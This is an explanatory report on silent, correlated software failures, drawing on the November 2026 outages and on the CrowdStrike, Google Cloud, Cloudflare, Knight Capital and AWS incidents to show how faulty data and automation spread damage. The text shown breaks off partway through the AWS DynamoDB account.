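# Silent, correlated software failures: how they happen, what they cost compared with cyberattacks, and what they mean for AI agents

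## What counts as a silent, correlated software failure

A silent, correlated software failure is an unintended breakdown that affects many computer systems at once because they have something in common, and that either starts without warning or runs without triggering an alarm. The subject drew wide public attention in November 2026, when seven large American organisations had outages within six days and many people concluded that hackers were responsible.

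### The week of 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, failed on Thursday 12 November and stayed down for nearly 24 hours, according to the timeline in Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, and Workday, a supplier of payroll and personnel software, had an outage. On Monday payments at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, ran late, and United Airlines delayed flights. On Tuesday a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline during maintenance, and several Apple services stopped after an internal update, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

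Social media posts had predicted that hackers would launch a global cyberattack on 17 November, emptying bank accounts and cutting off the internet for three months. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes how users tied the real outages to that prediction. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" (*Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). Senator Rick Scott complained that people felt they were not getting the whole story (quoted in Waldvogel, *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once*, 2026). Hackers did break into the web software company Optimizely in the same days, and the celebrity news site TMZ inflated this into a worldwide attack, according to the TechRadar column *Hey,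 you stuffing cash into your mattress*.

All seven organisations said they had not been hacked, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. (The 450 million is roughly the number of people who use Microsoft 365. Nobody has counted how many of them lost service.) Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile involvement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told House lawmakers that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes.

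The evidence behind those denials is uneven. Microsoft published a detailed account that names a defect and the conditions that exposed it, which is close to the best evidence one could expect. The FAA traced the problem to network equipment at two sites, but on 15 November investigators still had no root cause, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. United called its problem a "technology outage" and gave no further explanation. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything.

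Clayton's explanation was that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems around the same time. This fits the NSA outage, which he attributed to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. It fits the FAA outage less well, since the FAA's contractor was replacing a copper line with fibre, and it hardly fits the Workday outage. The week as a whole was therefore probably not one correlated failure. At most, the seven organisations were all under pressure to change old systems quickly, which makes outages more likely everywhere but doesn't make one cause another. The correlation that matters is within a single incident, where one fault takes down many customers and offices together.

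### No adversary, correlated, silent

The Workday outage is the clearest example of a failure with no adversary, since nobody was trying to do harm, though someone may well have made a mistake. It began during a test of the company's disaster recovery site, a duplicate installation kept ready in case the main one is lost. Services at the duplicate site connected to the live databases, and Workday shut customers out while it checked the data, according to a customer message cited in Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

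An incident can still count as a failure when the threat of an attack prompted the change that caused it. For about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, disrupted service to customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers had been changing their software to protect customers from a newly disclosed security hole. The change itself caused the disruption, and no attacker was involved.

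A failure is correlated when many systems fail together because they share a component, a change, an input or a supplier. The Microsoft outage hit organizations that had little in common except their supplier. They included hundreds of hospitals and clinics in Britain's National Health Service, the Philippine Supreme Court, a Japanese government office system and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

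Sharing a supplier can make the worst day far worse, even if the supplier is more competent than its customers and reduces their average downtime. Suppose that 100 hospitals each run their own mail server, and that each server is down one day in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that ten or more are down on any given day is about 1 in 60 million billion, too small to expect it even once in the lifetime of the universe. If all 100 instead rent their mail from one provider that is also down one day in a thousand, each hospital loses as many days as before, on average, but they all lose the same days, roughly once every three years. On such a day, no hospital can send urgent referrals through a neighbour, because every neighbour's mail is down too.

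"Silent" has two meanings, and they call for different defences. One is a hidden defect, which engineers call a latent defect. This is a fault in an installed system that shows no symptoms until a particular condition arises. The defect behind Microsoft's global M365 outage was of this kind. Microsoft had introduced it with a fix that began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reported. Everyone noticed the resulting outage within minutes.

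A silent error is a wrong result that arrives with no error message or alarm. For example, a payroll program might apply last year's tax rate and still print every payslip on time. Workday may have come close to a silent error. If it had left its service open while the data were inconsistent, customers could have read or used wrong records without any warning. It chose a visible outage instead, which was better because users could tell the system was down.

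"Silent" has a different meaning in the insurance term "silent cyber", which refers to ordinary property or liability policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes computer-related losses. The insurer may therefore have to pay for a risk it never priced.

### Code, configuration, updates and redundancy

Most of the services in these stories run on servers, which are computers that answer requests from other computers, such as requests to show a mailbox or approve a payment. A server's behavior depends on its code, which is the instructions that programmers write, and on its configuration, which is the settings and data that determine how that code behaves. Similarly, a household thermostat has a built-in rule to turn on the heating when the room is colder than the chosen temperature, and the chosen temperature is its configuration. If someone enters 91 degrees instead of 19, the thermostat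 will overheat the house even though it follows its rule correctly.

The dispute over the FAA's routers, the devices that direct traffic through a network, is about whether the equipment failed or worked as configured. *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*, in International Business Times UK, quotes Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, as insisting that the equipment had not failed and "functioned as it was configured to by the installer". The company has an interest in saying so, and its statement does not establish who chose the settings or whether they were wrong. But the distinction is sound, because a network can collapse even when every device in it works as configured.

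Configuration also includes data files that programs load while they run. Cloudflare's larger outage, on 18 November 2025, followed the failed rollout of new data for a program that distinguishes human visitors from bots. The program could not read the data. ChatGPT, Spotify and X went down, and Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025) reported that the interruption lasted about three hours.

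An update replaces code or configuration on machines already in use, and a patch is an update that repairs a defect, often a security hole. Suppliers commonly send updates over the internet, and customers' machines install them unattended. Careful suppliers use a staged rollout, in which they send the change to a small share of machines first and to more only if those keep working. If something breaks, they roll back the change by restoring the previous version. Both precautions work best against faults that appear early. Microsoft's engineers, for example, could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old and had to build a new update to undo it.

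Redundancy means having more of something than the job requires, such as a second server that takes over when the first one stops, a switch engineers call a failover. The NSA pointed to its "multiple layers of redundancy" when it assured the public that its critical work had continued. Spares protect well against worn-out disks and cut cables, which tend to affect one machine at a time, but poorly against a software fault, because a second copy of the program contains the same fault. When one shared cause disables several redundant parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

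### How a failure differs from an attack

An accident and an attack look the same to a clerk who cannot open her email. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the network security company Infoblox, advised in Entrepreneur that people should assume an outage by default. That is a sensible starting point, but it rests on a judgement about which is more common, so any particular case could still be an attack. The differences appear later, in who is harmed, when the harm occurs, and what ends the disruption.

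An attacker usually picks victims for their money or their secrets. A fault reaches whoever runs the component in the state that exposes it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed Windows computers and left Mac and Linux machines alone. Among the organisations in trouble that day, according to CBS News' *Internet outages hit Microsoft clients globally, but CrowdStrike says no cyberattack*, were American airlines, German hospitals, British pharmacies and the BBC's television network for children. No extortionist would have drawn up that list. (The line is less clean for malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, which can spread well past any target their makers had in mind.)

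Nobody chooses when a failure happens either, but the timing isn't random. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: capacity reduced by maintenance, extra traffic from its Teams chat service, and peak demand in North America. Each was within the normal range. A fault that needs heavy load will tend to appear when the most people are relying on the service, which is also when an attacker might choose to strike. The FAA's contractor was working on a Friday afternoon because maintenance at the agency's remote sites typically took place during the day.

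A more useful difference between faults and attacks is that a fault does not adapt. Once L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, had blocked the two troublesome sites, the network stabilised. The FAA also switched off one function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. An intruder shut out of two sites would have looked for a third. Testing and staged rollouts can protect well against accidents because defects are not designed to evade them, whereas malicious code may be designed to stay inactive during a test. Defects can still escape tests by chance. Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because its laboratories focused on machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more.

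The supplier also helps the victim with the repair. CrowdStrike had identified the defect and issued a corrected update by the time its chief executive made his first statement, while the victim of an intrusion has to work out what the intruder did without the intruder's help. Recovery can still be slow. Omer Grossman of the security company CyberArk pointed out that the crashed computers could not be fixed remotely, so someone had to repair them one by one, which he expected to take days. The party that knows most about the fault is also often one that may have to pay for it. The FAA's equipment went to an L3Harris laboratory for examination while L3Harris's own installation work was under investigation, although FAA staff took part in the examination.

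Much of computer security consists of checking identity and permission, so an attacker has to steal or forge access that a supplier or careless colleague already has. A digital signature, for instance, shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct. A faulty update from the real supplier passes the check, installs itself with the permissions the customer granted, and does its damage from inside. The same applies to people with legitimate access. L3Harris, for example, was authorized to install a router in Arkansas.

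### Whether the difference matters

Some attackers break into a software company and plant code in a genuine update, which reaches the same customers through the same channel as CrowdStrike's defect did. One can therefore argue that the main danger is the dependency, and that intent matters little. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said the November outages showed how far the effects of a single technical failure or update can spread through interconnected systems. Axios made a similar point a year earlier, that much of the internet depends on a handful of infrastructure operators. A hospital that has lost its email needs paper forms and a telephone list whether the cause was an attack or a defect, so the money it spends on them protects it against both.

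Each of the two dangers also increases the other. After Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) described how an attacker could exploit one. Some website owners bypassed Cloudflare to get back online, and that change shows up in the public records that direct internet traffic. Anyone watching those records would know that the sites had lost Cloudflare's protection and that it was a good time to attack. Fear of attack, in turn, pushes organisations to patch in a hurry, which can cause outages.

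This is a strong argument for studying shared dependencies first, and it holds for most of an ordinary organisation's planning. It fails when a defence against one danger increases exposure to the other. Installing every patch on the day it appears closes security holes sooner, but it also means that a bad patch will break more machines. Cloudflare faced a similar choice when it revised its procedures. It wrote that if its bot-detection program receives unreadable data again, the program will keep using the old configuration or, if there is none, let traffic through unchecked, since that is much better than downtime. This is clearly right for an accident, but during an attack by automated traffic, letting traffic through unchecked would admit the bots that the program is meant to block.

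## One change that reaches every machine

The simplest way for one fault to stop many machines is for a supplier to send it to all of them at once. CrowdStrike did this on Friday 19 July 2024 and later published a detailed description of the fault. Google and Cloudflare did much the same to their own servers in 2025. In all three cases, the programs that crashed were already in service and failed when they received new data.

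### Two kinds of update

Companies install CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, to detect intruders. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, monitors other programs for patterns typical of attacks. To monitor them closely enough, the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware. If a word processor tries to read memory that isn't there, Windows closes it and other programs keep running. If a kernel component does the same, Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen, because every other program depends on the kernel. CrowdStrike's kernel component also loads early each time the computer starts, so that malicious software cannot start before it.

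CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. New program code went through automated and manual tests, then to the computers of CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. The other kind of update, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, was a file of detection patterns for the code already installed. Because attackers change their methods quickly, CrowdStrike sent these files out without a staged rollout once an automated checking program, the Content Validator, had approved them. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the code, but they had no similar way to delay the patterns.

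A kernel driver read the company's pattern files, so a bad file could do as much damage as a bad driver. The review correctly notes that a pattern file "is not code or a kernel driver", which helps explain why the company handled such files more leniently.

### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a feature to look for attacks that abuse named pipes, the channels through which programs on a Windows computer pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor's developers designed a template for this feature with numbered fields, and the company's threat specialists filled in copies of it, each describing one kind of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sent the completed copies to customers in a file called Channel File 291.

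Whenever a program on the customer's computer created a named pipe, the sensor gathered facts about the event into a numbered list and compared each fact with the field in the same position on the completed forms. A field could contain a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

The form had 21 fields. The code that gathered the facts supplied 20.

The missing 21st fact made no difference as long as the last field held a wildcard, because a wildcard matches any value and the sensor never had to look for one. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more completed forms, and one of them had a specific pattern in field 21. The sensor now had to fetch a 21st fact, but its list held only 20 memory addresses, each leading to a piece of text. It found an unrelated number where the 21st address would have been, treated that number as an address, and tried to read what was stored there.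 There was no valid memory at that location, and because the attempt took place in the kernel, Windows halted.

The standard protection against this mistake is to compare the position with the length of the list before reading. The sensor did not make this check here. CrowdStrike added it on 25 July, six days after the crash.

### Why the tests passed

CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch for nearly five months. When the company built the sensor, no tool compared the number of fields in the form with the number of facts in the code. The developers then ran a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, but the person who prepared the test file had put a wildcard in field 21 every time. In March, the company ran a stress test to see whether the new feature would slow computers down or interfere with other software. The form used in that test matched any possible value, so it gave the sensor plenty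 of work but never required the 21st fact.

Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers did not help either. CrowdStrike has each new sensor version certified with that day's pattern files, but nobody repeats the certification when the files change.

Four completed forms went out to customers in March and April and worked as intended. All four had a wildcard in field 21, so they repeated the same test for this defect. According to the preliminary review, the company felt safe releasing the July file because of the March testing, the earlier successful releases, and its trust in the validator, the only check that had examined the new file.

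The validator passed the July file because its completed forms matched the design of the blank form, which had 21 fields. The validator did not check how many facts the sensor would supply.

The two CrowdStrike documents differ in emphasis. In the preliminary review, CrowdStrike blamed "problematic content data" and a bug in the validator, which suggests that the validator missed a bad file. The later analysis shows that the file matched the company's own definition, but the installed code did not. In line with that analysis, CrowdStrike changed the sensor to supply all 21 facts. For sensors that still supplied 20, it changed the validator to allow only a wildcard in field 21.

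One test with a specific pattern in the last of the 21 fields would have found the defect. Testing every combination was unrealistic. If each field can hold either a wildcard or a specific pattern, there are about 2.1 million combinations, even before counting the different possible patterns. CrowdStrike has since added automated tests that put a specific pattern in each field.

CrowdStrike could have taken an even simpler precaution by loading the July file on a single Windows test computer and leaving it running for a while. That computer would almost certainly have crashed, because the crash came the next time the sensor processed a named-pipe event and did not depend on heavy load or a rare setting. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* fairly criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator to approve updates instead of testing how they behaved on real machines.

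### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 1,800 devices a second. Microsoft attributed the wide economic damage to the use of CrowdStrike by many companies that run critical services.

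A computer that was off during those 78 minutes was not affected. The release came just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so an American office laptop had a good chance of being closed, but hospital servers and airport displays that run all night were on.

The withdrawal came too late for machines that already had the file on their disks. Each time such a computer started, the sensor loaded early, read the file and crashed, usually before the computer could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) therefore gave separate instructions for machines that could not stay online. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software, and delete the file. Disk encryption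 made this slower, since a technician may need a long recovery key to unlock the disk. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covered a way around this problem for BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows.

If each of the 8.5 million devices took one person 15 minutes to fix, the labour would come to about 2.1 million hours. That is more than 1,000 people working for a year, not counting travel time to machines in remote places.

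Some computers recovered without a visit. On 23 July CrowdStrike added the faulty file to a list of known bad files that its sensors check over the internet. A crashing computer with a fast enough connection could receive the updated list before it crashed again, and repair itself. The company could probably have saved its customers a lot of work by doing this on the first day, although it is unclear how many machines recovered this way.

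CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level in the week before the update by the evening of 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure amounts to a full recovery. Both figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they understate the share of crashed machines that were still waiting for repair.

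### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

CrowdStrike's file went to computers owned by thousands of different customers. Google's outage happened through the same mechanism, but on machines that Google's own engineers controlled. Google Cloud provides computing and software to other businesses, whose programs send it requests. Before Google Cloud answers a request, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded its quota, the amount of use that Google allows it.

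Each region of the world has its own copy of Service Control and its own database of policies. This separation should act as a fault boundary, which keeps a failure in one part of a system from reaching the rest. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every new policy record to every region's database almost instantly.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers released the code region by region. Every region kept working, but this was weak evidence that the code was safe, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none took place during the rollout.

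The policy change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. It contained unintended blank fields and reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to follow a null pointer, a reference to data that did not exist, and had no instructions for handling the error. Service Control crashed around the world, restarted, read the same record and crashed again. In its first short report, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update", so the bad record may have come from another program rather than an engineer's typing mistake. The full report does not explain how the fields came to be blank.

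Google's engineers were at work within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code included an emergency switch, a "red button" that turned off the faulty check, and engineers had activated it everywhere within 40 minutes. Customers waited longer for service to recover. The status updates collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) show that most regions recovered about two hours after the start. The large us-central1 region took about an hour more because the many restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all had to read. One AI service, Vertex AI Online Prediction, was not fully back for seven and a half hours.

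Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so Google posted its first notice of the outage about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' own monitoring also ran on Google Cloud, so they received no alarm.

Google said a feature flag would have prevented the incident. A feature flag keeps new code switched off until someone enables it, usually for a few internal projects first. "If this had been flag protected, the issue would have been caught in staging," Google wrote in its report, referring to the test environment used before live release. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questioned whether staging would have caught the fault, since it took two weeks to appear in live use.

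Whether a flag would have prevented the outage depends on how Google used it. If engineers had enabled the flag region by region in early June, when the database held no policy that used the new code, they would have seen nothing wrong. By 12 June the flag would have been on everywhere, and the outage would have been the same. If they had left the code off until the first real policy was ready, and then enabled both for one internal project, they would have had a good chance of seeing the crash there. Google's list includes a more dependable remedy, which is to copy policy data to the regions gradually, with enough time to notice problems.

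Surfing Complexity also complained that outsiders cannot tell what was going on during development, and so cannot know how the incident became possible. This limits all three companies' reports. They are detailed about what the software did, and fairly credible because they include a good deal that is embarrassing. They contain much less about why a capable programmer left out an error check, or whether a deadline contributed.

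### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The Cloudflare outage began when an engineer changed access permissions in a database, which led an automated process to produce a faulty file.

Cloudflare's bot-detection program uses a model to give each request to a website a bot score. The model relies on a list of features, which are individual traits of a request. An automated process regenerates the list from a database every five minutes and sends it to every server, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

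At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare began giving database users explicit access to some underlying tables that they could previously use only indirectly, to improve security and reliability (Cloudflare, 2025). The process that built the feature list queried the database for the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which database the table should be in. Before the change, the results covered only one database. Now they also covered a second, which had a table of the same name, so the columns appeared twice.

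The program that handles web traffic reserved space for at most 200 features. The normal list had about 60, and the new one had more than 200. (Cloudflare also wrote that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and did not explain the discrepancy.) The limit was meant to keep the program from using too much memory, and the program did detect that the file was too large. But the programmer had written the next instruction as though loading the file could not fail, so when it failed, the program stopped and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

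Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This is normally good practice, but here it made the failure harder to understand, because each new list was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster produced it. The gradual rollout made bad lists less frequent but did not limit how far they spread. If a third of the cluster had the change, about a third of the lists would be bad, and each bad list would go to the entire network.

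As a result, Cloudflare's network failed, recovered for a few minutes, and failed again. Internal software faults rarely behave like this, so engineers suspected an attack. A network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently been flooding targets with very large amounts of traffic, and the engineers worried that this was another such attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure so that it stays up during an outage, coincidentally went down at the same time, which made some on the team suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

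The first errors on customer traffic came at 11:28, and an automated test raised the alarm three minutes later. Engineers first focused on an internal storage service that was visibly performing poorly, and they weren't confident until 13:37 that the bot-detection file was the cause. They stopped the process that produced it at 14:24 and had an older, working version on all servers by 14:30. Finding the cause took most of those three hours. The last affected services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

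Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare to change their settings and work around the failure. The login page used a Cloudflare product to check that visitors were human, and that product had failed too.

### The three failures compared

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A file of detection patterns, with a specific pattern in field 21 | A quota policy with blank fields | A database permission, which led to duplicate entries in a file for detecting bots |
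| What check existed | An automated validator, plus earlier tests of the sensor | A region-by-region rollout of the code that read the policy | A limit of 200 features in the program that read the file |
| Why the fault got past it | The validator compared the file with a definition of 21 fields, and the earlier tests used a wildcard in the last one | No policy during the rollout caused the faulty code to run | The limit detected the file, but the program crashed instead of rejecting it |
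| Time to full spread | At most 78 minutes, to machines that were online | Seconds | Rapid for each file (no exact figure), with a new file every five minutes |
| Time to repair | Nearly 6 days for 97% of sensors to be online, nearly 11 days for 99% | About 2 hours for most regions, 3 for the last, over 7 for one product | About 3 hours for most traffic, over 5½ for everything |

The three outages had similar defects but very different repair times. Each program failed because it received data in a form its programmer had not planned for, and a few extra lines of code would have prevented each crash. Google and Cloudflare recovered in hours because their machines kept running when one program failed, and because their own engineers could reach all of the machines over the network. CrowdStrike's engineers had neither advantage. The severity of such a fault therefore depends heavily on where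 the program runs and who can reach it, and a customer can find out both before buying.

### Data as an untested route

Each company trusted the data that controls its programs more than the programs themselves, so it sent the data out faster and with less testing. CrowdStrike tested new code on its own staff but sent new patterns to everyone. Google released code region by region but copied policies worldwide in seconds. Cloudflare changed its database in stages but sent the resulting file to its whole network every few minutes.

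There were good reasons for the speed. A new detection pattern is most useful while the attack is new, and a quota that differs from region to region invites abuse. Although data can determine which of a program's instructions run, it also seems safer than code, because a list of features or a row of numbers contains no instructions itself. When CrowdStrike put a pattern in field 21, the sensor carried out a step that had never run on a customer's machine. The code was months old and the data was a few lines long, but no one had tried them together.

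A staged rollout of code therefore shows only that the program works with the data in circulation during the rollout. Even if Google's engineers had stretched their rollout over two months instead of completing it before 12 June, they would have learned nothing more about the defect unless a policy that triggered it had appeared in that time.

Ordinary programming errors, more than the data itself, caused these three global outages. A length check in the sensor, a test for blank fields in Service Control and a sensible reaction to an oversized file at Cloudflare would have reduced each outage to a logged error. All three companies promised improvements of this kind. Cloudflare, which before November had assumed that files generated by its own systems were valid, said it would treat them with the same suspicion as input from users, which programmers have long been taught to distrust.

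But error handling protects only against failures in the places where a programmer thinks to look. Releasing data in stages can limit the harm from defects nobody foresaw, as long as the damage appears quickly and someone is watching. In all three crashes, the programs failed almost as soon as they used the new data. CrowdStrike now sends pattern files to small groups of machines first and lets customers decide when to receive them. Google said it would spread global data gradually "regardless of the business need" for speed. For quotas this seems an easy choice, because the drawback is that some regions work with slightly outdated limits for a while. For attack patterns it is harder, because the customers who receive them last go without protection in the meantime.

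Releasing the file in stages and watching only for crashes would still have missed part of the Cloudflare failure. The company was moving customers from an older version of its traffic program to a newer one, and only the newer version crashed. The older version accepted the bad file, kept running, and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people, while Cloudflare's servers reported no errors for that traffic.

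## Automation that acts on wrong data

Cloudflare's older traffic program accepted the bad file and kept running. This kind of failure can be worse than a crash, because a program that keeps acting on wrong data can add to the damage with each action.

### Read, decide, act, repeat

Automation that acts on data runs in a loop. It takes a reading, applies a rule to it, acts, and starts again. A thermostat does this with temperature. If its sensor hangs in a cold draught, it may read 12 degrees in a room that is at 25, and the boiler will come on and stay on for as long as the reading stays wrong. The loop cannot correct the mistake, because the sensor is its only source of information about the room.

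The wrong reading does harm only if the system is still allowed to act on it. If the same sensor only fed a wall display, people in the room would notice they were hot and ignore the display. A boiler with a separate cut-out at 30 degrees would make the room stuffy and then shut off.

A rough rule gives the size of the loss:

loss ≈ actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until someone stops it

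Companies often automate a task to raise the first number. The second depends on what they allow the system to do, and the third depends on how soon someone notices the problem and knows what to switch off.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, took customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled them by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. A router like this has to count the shares it has already bought or sold so that it stops when the parent order is complete. On 1 August 2012, part of SMARS ran without that count. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor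 denied the findings.

The trouble began with Power Peg, an old routine that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the function that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the SMARS program and did not retest Power Peg. For the next seven years, Knight's servers held a hidden defect that would make Power Peg send child orders without end if anything started it.

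The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new SMARS code to take part. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" could only start the new code. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

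The rollout was staged, but it probably revealed nothing because the orders that would set the flag were for a programme that had not opened yet. Google's region-by-region release in 2025 failed to expose its defect for the same reason.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight began receiving customers' orders for the new programme. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

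When trading started, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which processed 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each one long after it had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They tried a standard remedy, rolling back the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old code was still on those servers and they too began running Power Peg whenever an order arrived with the flag set.

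By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks that it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

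Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives about $10.2 million a minute. In terms of the rule, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost about $115 on each. These are averages, since the rate of trading must have changed after the attempted repair, and Knight realised the loss later, when it closed the positions. Much of the loss came from speed. At $115 an order, a person who typed in ten such orders a minute for 45 minutes would have lost about $52,000.

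### The figures Knight already had

The simplest check would have been to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, as the SEC pointed out. A ratio of thousands to one is implausible for any router in any market conditions. Another part of Knight's order system had already recorded that the 212 parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information on to SMARS.

Knight had also set a maximum position of $2 million for the 33 Account, the holding account where the unexplained trades collected. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. Exceeding the limit did not stop the orders, because Knight had not connected it to the program that sent them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, on a monitoring screen that did not display the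 limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not quickly work out where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

An automatic stop at $200 million, a hundred times the limit, would have taken effect after about 80 seconds at the average pace and kept the loss to roughly $14 million. Knight knew how to build one, since one of its trading groups had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much.

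Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test, the same kind of exercise that led to Workday's outage 15 years later. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to generate its price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. It did not ask how its other systems would behave on wrong data, and it had no way to test whether they were relying on stale data. The SEC criticised Knight's habit of fixing only the problem that had just occurred.

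Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

Knight's automation repeated a small mistake millions of times. The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, started with one wrong overwrite and one wrong deletion.

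AWS provides a database service called DynamoDB. To use it, a program first has to look up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use. DynamoDB runs behind a very large number of load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests over many servers, and their addresses change as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service, far too many to edit by hand.

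According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner checks the health and capacity of the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which is a list of addresses to publish. Programs called Enactors carry out the plans by updating the DNS records. For safety, AWS runs three Enactors independently, each in a separate group of data centres.

Late in the evening of 19 October, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region:

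1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. It ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of the newest, applied it quickly to every record, and then started a routine clean-up to delete plans that were much older than its own.
3. The slow Enactor now reached DynamoDB's main regional record and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it was made, but by this time the answer was out of date.
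4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, because of its age. This plan was now the one in force, so every address in the record disappeared.

The deletion left the record empty and the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand. This kind of defect is called a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. AWS described the interaction as unlikely. It could happen only because more than one Enactor ran at the same time, an arrangement meant to make the system more reliable.

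From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address in the region got no usable answer. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the database itself had failed. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

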